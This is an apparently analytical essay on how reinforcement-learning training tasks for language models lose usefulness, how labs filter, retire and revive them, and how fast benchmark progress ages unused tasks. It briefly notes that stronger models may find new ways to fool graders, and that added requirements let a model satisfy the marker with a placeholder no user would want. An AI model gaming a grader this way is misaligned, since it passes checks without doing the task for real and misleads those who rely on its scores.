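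A task's weight is 0.24 at a pass rate of 40 percent and 0.05 at 5 percent. In a suite of mostly hard tasks, the easier ones have pass rates closer to 50 percent, so the model learns them faster. Ordinary GRPO uses the square root of this weight, which gives 0.49 and 0.22 and reduces the ratio from about five to one to about two to one.

Decugis and colleagues track this on the log-odds scale, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They describe a period of training by

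$$\ell_{\text{after}} = \Lambda + \nu\,\ell_{\text{before}} + \text{noise}.$$

The shift $\Lambda$ is the improvement that all tasks share. The stretch $\nu$ is above 1 if easy tasks moved further than hard ones, and below 1 if hard tasks did. For a model trained on software tasks with Dr. GRPO, the fitted stretch was 1.23, close to the 1.19 predicted from the weights and the starting pass rates.

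If the shift were 1.3, for example, and there were no stretch, a task at 80 percent would rise to 94 percent and one at 10 percent would rise to 29 percent. With a stretch of 1.23, they would rise to 95 and 20 percent. The easy task would then be past every cut-off above except 100 percent, while the hard task would have improved less than without the stretch.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how long a task lasts. The average pass rate on the training tasks rose from 44 to 74 percent, which multiplies the odds of success by about 3.6. If every task's odds grew by this factor in each comparable run, a task that started at 30 percent would reach 70 percent after about 1.3 runs. One that started at 2.5 percent, near the interviewees' floor, would need about 3.5 runs to reach 70 percent and about 4.6 to reach 90 percent.

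These figures could be too high or too low. The model hadn't been through reinforcement learning before, and later runs would probably bring smaller gains. But when pass rates are spread out, the average changes less than the pass rate on a typical task, so the real shift may have been larger. As a rough guide, one strong run uses up most tasks of medium difficulty, and hard tasks last for several runs.

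Most of this wear comes from the model getting better at this kind of task, not from practising the individual tasks. In the same experiment, the pass rate on software tasks that the model had never trained on rose from 44 to 77 percent, at least as much as on the training tasks. Late in the run, the model did as well on training tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had practised. A lab therefore can't keep a task useful just by leaving it out of training if it trains on similar ones.

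The tasks left unsolved after such a run are less useful than their number suggests, because they are often noisy or out of reach, as Decugis and colleagues observe. Some training rules weight tasks by difficulty, which changes the order in which they are used up. Giving hard tasks more weight slows the build-up of unsolved ones. In MaxRL, which Washbourne and colleagues used, the weight is $1-p$, where $p$ is the task's pass rate, so it falls steadily as a task gets easier. FADE, which Decugis and colleagues propose, multiplies the usual update by a factor that is largest for tasks with pass rates near the model's current average. If the model solves a quarter of its tasks on average, tasks with pass rates near 25 percent get the most weight, and the focus moves to easier tasks as the average rises.

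### What a useless group costs

Labs care about these thresholds because long tasks are expensive to run. Erdil and colleagues estimate that one group of 64 rollouts costs $480, or $2,400 over the five uses they assume. But they based this estimate on a forecast of rollout length a year ahead. At the 100,000 tokens per rollout they were seeing in August 2025, the same group would have cost $96.

Koyluoglu's statistical model of the mathematics problems predicts that 27 percent of groups of 64 would have zero variance, compared with 52 percent of groups of eight. If a suite of long tasks had the same mix of difficulty, the average waste would be

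$$0.27 \times \$480 \approx \$130$$

for every task the trainer draws. Each useful group would then cost about $660. In one pass through 100,000 tasks, zero-variance groups would use about $13 million of the $48 million total.

A new task usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. At $480 a group, running a solved task once can cost more than buying a cheap replacement. A lab with long tasks therefore has good reason to retire them early, even if the model could still learn a little from them.

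The lab also has reason to measure pass rates first. Eight trial rollouts would cost $60 per task at the same prices, one eighth of a full group. If the lab plans to run every task once, measuring saves money when it correctly removes more than one task in eight. Eight attempts give a noisy estimate, however, which makes the calculation less favourable. When Koyluoglu measured 500 problems again with 16 attempts each, 34 percent moved to a different bin.

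### Three rounds of filtering, worked through

In an illustrative example, a lab owns 10,000 tasks, and each round of training multiplies the model's odds of success on every task by four, a little more than in the software experiment. Before each round, the lab measures the model's success rate on every task it hasn't retired. It retires tasks above 90 percent and sets aside those below 2.5 percent to test again before the next round.

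| Number of tasks | Pass rate at first filter | At second filter | At third filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1,500 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 1,500 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 94% | Retired |
| 1,000 | 97% | Retired | Retired |

The first filter retires the 1,000 easiest tasks and sets aside the 3,500 hardest, leaving 5,500 for training. The second retires another 1,000 but adds 1,500 that are no longer too hard, so the training set grows to 6,000. The third retires 1,500 more and adds none, which leaves 4,500 tasks in use, 3,500 retired and 2,000 still too hard. Most of those 2,000 will become usable after one more round if they are sound, but any that are broken will stay unusable.

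The cut-offs make a large difference to how many tasks stay in use. If the lab retired tasks at 70 percent instead of 90, it would have 3,000 tasks in use after the third filter and 5,000 retired. It would also have only 3,000 in use if it kept the 90 percent cut-off but deleted the hard tasks at the first filter instead of setting them aside. It would then lose 1,500 tasks that were about to become useful, along with any sound ones among the hardest 2,000.

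## Whether used-up tasks can be made useful again

In the worked example, the lab had retired 3,500 of its 10,000 tasks after three rounds of filtering. A lab can often get more training out of such tasks, but only if it starts the model at a different point, scores the attempts differently, makes the tasks harder, or keeps the environment and writes new tasks for it.

### Repeating solved tasks unchanged

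Training a model further on tasks it already solves almost every time improves it very little. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, attempt each of 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times. The model never failed on 2,455 problems and failed one to seven times on another 2,147. They then trained it on those 2,147 with standard reinforcement learning, using groups of 16 attempts per problem. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. Training on all 7,500 problems instead raised it to 40.9 percent.

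*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing happening in a much longer run. Developers had trained the model ProRL-1.5B-v2 on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving, which took more than 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 points.

Choosing more carefully which problems to repeat saves training time but doesn't seem to raise final accuracy. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a trainer that stores the problems with the most informative scores and reuses them later. A model trained this way reached high accuracy sooner than one trained normally, but the two ended up equally accurate.

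### Starting from the model's own mistakes

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues argue that a nearly solved problem can still teach a model something, but that the failures are too rare to learn from. Their method, *failure-prefix conditioning*, makes failures common by starting the model partway along a wrong path:

1. The lab collects one wrong rollout for each nearly solved problem.
2. It cuts that rollout off after 10 percent of its length, after 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent.
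3. The model continues from each cut 32 times, which gives a pass rate for every starting point. The longer the wrong beginning, the less often the model usually recovers.
4. The lab keeps the beginning whose pass rate is closest to 50 percent.
5. In training, the model receives the problem together with this wrong beginning, and earns the reward only if it still reaches the right answer.

With this change, the same 2,147 problems raised the average score from 40.6 to 44.5 percent. The team also trained the model on 2,147 new problems that it solved about half the time. These brought it to 44.0 percent, or 44.4 with a higher limit on answer length. In this experiment, the revived problems helped about as much as new ones of ideal difficulty. The exact place where the wrong rollout was cut made little difference, since always keeping the first half gave 44.3 percent and made the third and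 fourth steps unnecessary.

The revived problems teach something slightly different from the originals. When Kim, Shrestha and colleagues gave the model the first 30 percent of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 12 points before training and by only 6.5 after. But the first 30 percent of a correct solution also helped less after training, raising accuracy by 12.1 points instead of 20. The model seems to have learned to rely less on its own earlier reasoning, which helps more often than it hurts.

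The gains from a second round were much smaller. Progress stopped after about 600 training steps, so the team collected new failures from the improved model and trained for another 600. The score rose from 44.5 to 45.0.

The method also can't revive every task. The model had solved each of 4,602 problems at least 121 times out of 128, but fewer than half of these problems produced a failure that the method could start from. If the same share held for the 3,500 retired tasks in the worked example, the lab could revive about 1,600.

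Finding failures also costs money. At a pass rate of 99 percent, the model needs about 100 rollouts on average to produce one failure. The mathematics rollouts averaged about 3,500 tokens, so at the price of $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues assumed, the search would cost about $5 per problem. For software tasks with rollouts of 100,000 tokens, it would cost $150 per task, while the cheapest new tasks sell for about $200. The lab would also have to restore the files and programs to the state in which the failed attempt left them. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues tested only mathematics, on one small model, so their results don't show whether the method is worth the money for long tasks.

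### Learning from groups with identical scores

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, leave the task alone and change the calculation. Their method, RL-ZVP, replaces the zero advantages in a zero-variance group by giving each token an advantage of its own, based on how undecided the model was when it chose that token. They measure this with the *entropy* $H$, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens seem about equally likely. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, the advantage is

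$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if every rollout passes} \\ -\alpha\left(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\right) & \text{if every rollout fails} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. When every rollout passes, the update reinforces them all, most strongly at the points where the model could easily have gone another way. When every rollout fails, the update discourages them all, but least at those same points, so that the model stays willing to explore from there.

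Across six mathematics tests, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.84 points on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 5.15 points on one with 8 billion. Only part of this improvement is relevant to retired tasks. The larger model at first solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems in each batch, so most of its early zero-variance groups were failures.

Le, Jeon and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time on the smaller model, which gives a better guide. The full method averaged 49.9 percent on three tests. Without the groups in which every rollout passed, it averaged 47.3, barely above GRPO's 46.8, so solved problems contributed about 2.6 points. That gain depended on the weighting by entropy, because a version that rewarded every correct rollout equally scored 46.9.

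In a later test, *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found a much smaller gain from adding RL-ZVP to a GRPO trainer that already replayed selected problems. On language tasks, the average score rose from 28.7 to 29.0 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and from 47.4 to 47.5 for one with 2 billion. The extra signal may add little once a trainer makes good use of its other problems.

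Another option is to make the attempts more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses each problem's history to adjust the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), in order to get differing scores again from problems that had stopped producing them. It reports better results on several mathematics tests. On an easy task, though, a higher temperature may mostly produce careless slips that the model wouldn't make in normal use.

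### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give surprising evidence that solved tasks stay useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, repeatedly on one geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, almost matching the 35.9 percent it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

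Test scores kept rising after the model had learned to solve its one training problem, an effect Wang, Yang and colleagues call *post-saturation generalization*. With the geometry problem, the model was already solving it nearly every time before step 100, but its average test score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. With an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, the average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Late in training, the model's answers to the sail problem became a jumble of several languages that still contained the correct calculation, while its answers to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

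Part of the explanation is probably the number of attempts. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts per copy. At a pass rate of 99 percent, about 8 percent of groups contain both successes and failures, so about ten of the 128 groups in each step would still provide a training signal. A normal training run would attempt the same problem only a few times.

The rest seems to depend on an extra term in the training objective that rewards varied output, regardless of score. Without it, the model trained on the sail problem improved little after step 150. With this term alone and no reward for correct answers, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 63.4 percent. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on information from the problem's grader.

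### Does the single-problem result hold elsewhere?

Some of the gain comes from learning how to present an answer. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may solve a problem but fail to put the result where the marking program checks for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learning to present answers accounts for a large part of the improvement from some single problems and from the full set, but they find that a model learns more than this from the sail problem.

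Wang and colleagues also report gains outside mathematics. Training on the geometry problem raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 30.2 to 33.4 percent. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such figures. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, one commonly used type of marking program showed a gain of 30.6 points from reinforcement learning. That type of program counts only answers in a particular box, so a model's score can rise sharply when it gives the same answers in a new format. The 3.2-point gain from the geometry problem is small compared with the 30.6 points in that test.

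The measured improvement also depends on the model's starting score. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on the reasoning model that Kim, Shrestha and colleagues used. Training on 16 problems raised its MATH500 score from 71.0 to 82.4 percent. But Kim, Shrestha and colleagues measured 83.5 percent for the same model before training it, using different test settings that allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model adjusting to the test conditions.

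Results on other model families are weaker. The average score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5 percent to 19.0 after training on one problem, 21.0 after training on two, and 19.8 after training on the full set of 1,209. This model therefore gained little from any of the training.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and logic puzzles. They conclude that training on very few examples brings broad gains mainly where the model is already strong. On unfamiliar kinds of task, training on one example usually improved performance only on that kind, while ordinary training on a full set still worked. One possible reason is that Qwen models have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

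Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training with incorrect rewards improved a Qwen model but not Llama or OLMo, and attributes the improvement to memorised answers that the training brings out. Wu and colleagues think prior ability matters more. In their experiments, random rewards also helped Qwen and Llama on a type of puzzle that both were already fairly good at but neither appeared to have memorised.

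*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models keep improving after their training scores level off. The researchers trained several models on eight problems each and recorded when the training score reached 99 percent of its eventual maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH500 before that moment and at most 1.5 points afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it after only 55 steps, having gained 10.8 points, and then stopped improving. However, a larger Llama model gained another 7.1 points afterwards on one type of graph puzzle.

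However, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects improved them more.

These studies suggest that a few solved problems can bring out abilities a model acquired when it learned to predict text. That helps a lab at the start of reinforcement learning, when a handful of problems may improve a model as much as hundreds would. It is much less relevant to a lab that has just retired a task, because that lab's model has already had most of this benefit. The closest evidence for such a model is the gain of 0.1 points that Kim, Shrestha and colleagues got from 2,147 nearly solved problems.

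### Environments with adjustable difficulty

A lab can avoid the problem of fixed tasks by building environments that produce harder tasks as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues built 400 such environments by hand, from sources such as programming contests, logic puzzles and calculus. Each one has an instruction template, a task generator with a difficulty setting, and a grader. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher setting produces a longer list of numbers.

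Training starts at difficulty level 0. Once the model succeeds on at least 90 percent of its recent attempts at the highest available level, the trainer unlocks the next one. It also drops the lowest level when the range becomes too wide, so the model mostly sees problems near the limit of its ability. The difficulty level is adjusted separately for each environment. After 400 steps with 256 environments, the models had reached level 12 in some and were still at level 0 in others.

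Zeng and colleagues compared the adjustment with fixed ranges of difficulty in the same environments. When the range included only easy levels, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. The generator could still produce new problems, but these don't help once the model has mastered their level. When the range was very wide, learning continued slowly because few of the problems suited the model.

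They then took the model that had stopped improving on its 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments.

| Further training of ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Computing time | Average gain on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 3,600 hours | 0.49 points |
| 400 adjustable environments | about 1,100 hours | 3.37 points |

This comparison shows that the model could still learn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adjustable difficulty. The environments also contained new kinds of problem, and fixed problems of those kinds might have helped too. The experiment with fixed ranges is better evidence of that effect, since only the difficulty differed.

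Not every task has a natural difficulty setting. Zeng and colleagues designed their tasks so that anyone who can solve a harder problem, such as one with a longer list, can also solve an easier one. Fixing a bug in a code library has no comparable setting to adjust. Zeng and colleagues also leave open how to adjust difficulty when no program can check the answer, as in creative writing.

### Combining solved tasks

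A lab can also join solved tasks into a longer one that the model completes only if it gets every part right. If the model solves each of $n$ parts independently with probability $p$, it completes the whole with probability $p^n$. Joining two tasks with pass rates of 70 percent gives a task with a pass rate of 49 percent, and joining seven at 90 percent gives one at 48 percent. At 99 percent, the lab would need to join 69 tasks to lower the pass rate to one half.

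Joining tasks is an inefficient way to get mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail. If a model solves each of seven tasks 90 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts at the joined task will be mixed 99 percent of the time. Running the seven tasks separately, with eight attempts each, would take about the same compute and produce four mixed groups on average. It would also show which task the model failed, which a single score for the joined task doesn't.

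Combining tasks therefore makes most sense when the lab wants the model to complete long jobs without mistakes. Much office work consists of steps that a model can already do one at a time. In Kourabi and Patel's combined environment, which includes a simulated colleague, the parts also affect each other, so the model has to learn something it didn't learn from the parts separately.

### Adding requirements to a prompt

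When a language model marks the answers, a lab can make an old task harder by adding requirements to it. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 real requests from chatbot users, with a larger model as its tutor. Before each pass through the requests, the tutor compared two of the smaller model's answers to each request. If it rated them equally good, it added one requirement to the request and matching criteria to the marking scheme. Earlier requirements stayed in place, so a request could only get harder.

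One request was for a friendly email to an employee whose daughter had been ill, explaining that company policy requires a doctor's note for longer absences. Every answer scored 100. The tutor then added a requirement that the email name the specific policy. The average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5, and the answers now differed enough to learn from.

The results show that it matters how the lab makes the requests harder:

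| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 |
| Harder requests, written without looking at the model's answers | 50.2 |
| Original requests and marking scheme | 50.5 |
| Original requests, marking scheme adapted to the model | 51.0 |
| Requirements added where the model's answers were equally good | 52.0 |

Making every request harder in advance gave slightly worse results than leaving the requests alone. Changing only the marking scheme helped a little, but a new criterion can't separate answers that are equally good in every respect. In a separate comparison, Kim, Ho and colleagues had the tutor choose requirements based on a stronger model's answers. The average score over three tests was 42.8, compared with 43.2 when the tutor used answers from the model in training. A task made useful again for one model may therefore be less useful for another, though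 this difference is small.

Added requirements can also make a task less realistic. The request for the email never gave the policy's name, and one answer that scored 100 had inserted the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]". A lab that keeps adding requirements automatically could train its model to satisfy the marker in ways no user would want.

Kim, Ho and colleagues suggest that extra edge cases could play the same role in programming, but they haven't tested this. For the weekday bug, the lab might require the function to also handle dates before the calendar reform of 1582. The lab would need a new test for those dates and a reference fix that passes it, which is much of the work of making a new task.

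### What outlasts the tasks

A fixed task, such as one bug in one repository, is the first part of a suite to stop being useful. The lab can make it useful again by starting the model from a mistaken step or adding a requirement, but this gets harder each time because the model fails less often.

The repository itself can last longer, because Reflection's agents can delete one feature after another for the model to rebuild. A simulated application lasts longer still. On a copy of a shopping site, the model might first search for the cheapest kettle, then return a faulty one, and later dispute a missing refund.

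Even so, there is a limit to what a model can learn from one application. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every increase in the number of environments improved the results, even though a single environment could generate unlimited problems. They conclude that the variety of environments matters more than the number of problems. By the same reasoning, the five-hundredth task on a copied shopping site probably adds less than the first task in an unfamiliar application.

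Graders often remain useful after the tasks they were built for are used up. A program that checks whether an order went through works just as well after the model has learned to place orders, and it can check part of a harder task. Its main weakness is that a stronger model may find a new way to fool it. Pass-rate records become outdated sooner, and after a while they are reliable only for roughly ranking tasks by difficulty.

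A lab can also keep the successful rollouts and train a later model to imitate them. Rahman and colleagues found that such imitation can prepare a model for reinforcement learning if the examples include the full reasoning. Llama-3.2-3B first learned from worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and reinforcement learning on very little data then gave it skills that carried over to new problems. This failed when the model first learned from only the final solutions. A lab planning to reuse rollouts should therefore store the reasoning along with the answers.

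But imitation doesn't always help. Kim, Ho and colleagues also trained their small model to copy the larger model's answers to the 4,000 requests, and its average score fell from 49.1 to 46.1. The small model had already had a good deal of training, unlike the Llama base model. Stored rollouts are probably most useful for bringing a new model up to the level of an old one, but they can't show it how to do anything the old model never managed.

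| Part of the suite | Use after the model has solved the current tasks | What limits further use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Start from a wrong turn or add a requirement | Failures become too rare |
| Simulated application | Write new tasks for it | The range of things the application can do |
| Task generator | Raise the difficulty | It produces only one kind of problem |
| Grader | Check related or harder tasks | New ways to cheat |
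| Pass-rate records | Put tasks in a rough order | The figures describe an older model |
| Successful rollouts | Train a new model by imitation | They contain only what the old model could do |

### If models can build environments cheaply

This ranking of the layers assumes that new environments are expensive. If a lab can have a model build one for a few cents, an old generator is worth little to a buyer or a thief, even if it still works, because either could get a cheap replacement. Anderson's argument about cheap substitutes would then apply to the lasting parts of a suite as well as to its tasks.

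In 2025, models weren't yet good enough to build environments on their own. Zeng and colleagues tried the best available models and found it hard to maintain quality without people. Instructions were ambiguous, generators produced invalid or repetitive problems, and graders failed on unexpected answers. The models also struggled to design problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as computing a function's derivative and asking the model in training to recover the original function. The team decided that building all 400 environments by hand was worth the effort.

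Automated building has since become more common, and ClawEnvKit's environments cost only about eight cents each. Such prices cover generation but not the time it takes to discover that a grader accepts wrong answers. If Lee is right that grader quality is now the main limit, cheap building lowers the value of application copies and simple generators first. Graders that have withstood many attempts to cheat them should hold their value longer, until models can also find and fix grader faults cheaply.

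In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that AI abilities would jump suddenly, as some people expected, once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. Greenblatt thought that labs had been improving their environments all along, so the existing rate of progress already included the benefit. On this view, a lab needs a steady supply of better environments just to keep up its usual pace. Reviving old tasks can add to that supply, but a lab that relied on revival alone would probably fall behind.

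## How quickly general progress overtakes tasks nobody has trained on

An unused task becomes less useful over time because each new model starts out stronger than the last. Labs don't publish how their new models do on old, unused tasks. Public benchmarks are the closest substitute, since their questions stay the same from one model to the next and their makers usually ask developers not to train on them.

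### Two benchmarks and a common scale

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8 percent correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best models scored under 2 percent when it launched in November 2024. By September 2026 they had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts.

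Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these gains. A model that goes from 88 to 98 percent removes five sixths of its failures, while one that goes from 45 to 55 percent removes less than a fifth. The log-odds scale that Decugis and colleagues used, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, corrects for this. A pass rate of 50 percent is zero on this scale, and one, two and three units correspond to 73, 88 and 95 percent. A task whose pass rate rises from 30 to 90 percent gains 3.04 units, which takes it from the useful middle of the range to the point where many labs would retire it.

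For Humanity's Last Exam, the monthly gain is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.742}{0.258} - \ln\frac{0.08}{0.92}}{22 \text{ months}} = \frac{1.06 + 2.44}{22} \approx 0.16.$$

At that pace, 3.04 units take about 19 months. Performance on FrontierMath rose by at least 0.30 units a month, and at that rate the same gain would take 10 months or less.

### The length of task a model can complete

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has models attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating each model's pass rate to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's *time horizon*. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner than a person would.

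In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over its whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. METR published its latest measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months.

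The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself, because most human times in the new task set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

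METR's curve makes it possible to convert doublings into log-odds. If a model has horizon $h$ and a task takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \ln\frac{h}{t},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the horizon therefore adds $\beta \ln 2$ units on every task.

In a March 2026 analysis by METR, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent success and a little over one hour at 80 percent. The log-odds of success therefore fell by 1.39 over about three and a half doublings of task length, a slope of about 0.4 per doubling. But a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the two horizons became 9 hours and just over 2 hours, and the slope rose to about 0.66 per doubling.

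| Series | Log-odds gained per month | Time from 30 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | at least 0.30 | at most 10 months |
| METR, steeper curve | 0.18 | 17 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.16 | 19 months |
| METR, original curve | 0.11 | 27 months |

These calculations assume that models gain log-odds at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offer some support for this. They estimated each model's ability directly on a log-odds scale from METR's data, and after rescaling, the abilities almost coincided with METR's horizons, which had been doubling fairly regularly. But they also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a model could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading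 models are now well past that range.

### Single tasks move faster than averages

All four figures are averages over many tasks, and an average can rise slowly even when each task in it changes quickly. Suppose each task in a set of 100 goes from never solved to always solved within a month, and one task begins this change each week. The average then takes about two years to rise from zero to 100 percent.

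METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. A curve based only on task length predicted that this would happen in about 60 percent of cases.

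The split into thirds allows a rough correction if the log-odds of passing tasks of similar length follow a bell curve. Only a third of the tasks give mixed results over six attempts, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 units. If a model improves by one unit on every task, the log-odds of its average pass rate rise by only about 0.3. The log-odds for a single task would therefore rise about three times as fast as those for the average, which would shrink the 17 to 27 months from METR's curves to between five and nine.

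Success rates on some tasks rise even faster. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, measured about two months apart, on the six public tasks that the older model didn't always solve. The success rate stayed at zero on one task and rose to between 83 and 100 percent on the other five, including two that the older model had never solved. One of the five went from 25 to 86 percent, a gain of 2.9 log-odds units. METR examined these tasks because Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on them, so they show how fast a task can age, but not how fast tasks typically do.

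Six months to a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a single unused task that starts at 30 percent stays useful, though anything from one model release to two years is possible. A large stored collection lasts longer because its harder tasks become useful as models improve.

### Why benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in

Labs may train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's even if they leave out the benchmark itself. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public. Without them, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the likelier explanation is that several of them involve optimising code, which the model is generally good at.

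Training on similar material is a smaller problem here than it would be in measuring pure reasoning ability. A stored task about fixing date functions will age partly because the lab trains on other bugs in date functions. As Greenblatt argued, the general trend already includes the effect of better environments. The pace of progress on benchmarks would be misleading mainly if labs worked harder on famous tests than on the skills in their own suites, because ordinary tasks would then age more slowly than benchmark tasks.

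Test conditions also change. The 8 percent score on Humanity's Last Exam came from a model without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a copy of the test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, lists 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. A comparison by the software company Vellum gives 60.9 and 65.0 percent for the later Fable 5.1. Tools therefore added between 0.2 and 0.3 units, and removing them would lengthen the 19 months to about 21.

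Refusals can affect a score as much as tools do. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53 percent in outside testing and refused 9 percent of the questions. If those refusals counted as failures, the model answered about 58 percent of the remaining questions correctly, which matches the 57.8 percent without tools in Vellum's comparison.

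Progress on Humanity's Last Exam has also slowed. Mythos Preview, which METR had tested by May 2026, scored 64.7 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent at least six months later. That gain of 0.45 units is less than half what the long-run pace would have produced in that time. The remaining questions may be unusually hard, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them, which would lower even a perfect model's score.

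Broader measures, however, suggest that progress has sped up. Capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. If it is right, tasks stored today will become outdated faster than the averages since early 2025 suggest.

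### Whether longer tasks age more slowly

Longer tasks seem to lose their usefulness later, but there is little sign that they lose it more slowly once models begin to solve them. In METR's comparison of different curves, the version with a single slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. In that version, switching to a better model raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on a ten-hour task as on a one-hour task, though the ten-hour task starts from lower odds.

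The arithmetic of long tasks in which every step has to go right leads to the same conclusion. If each of $n$ steps fails with a small probability $e$, the pass rate depends almost entirely on the product $ne$:

$$p = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-ne).$$

To go from a 30 to a 90 percent success rate, $ne$ must fall from 1.20 to 0.105, so the model has to make about eleven times fewer errors per step. That factor is the same for 20 steps and for 200, although the longer task requires a lower error rate to reach 30 percent in the first place.

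*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has much longer tasks. Its developers chose 134 tasks on which no current agent could reach the highest possible performance, in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and formal mathematics. Experts needed 57.2 hours on average and up to 320 hours. If METR's trend continued to that length, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be three doublings, or about 11 months, away from an even chance of completing an ordinary 320-hour task. Models may take longer to reach that point on *EdgeBench* tasks, which were selected for being hard to finish. Many of the tasks also have graded scores, which can keep them useful for training after a pass-or-fail task of the same length has stopped providing a training signal.

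*EdgeBench* does report a doubling time of about three months, but for how quickly models learn during a single attempt. Each model worked on a task for 12 hours with feedback, and its average score followed the curve

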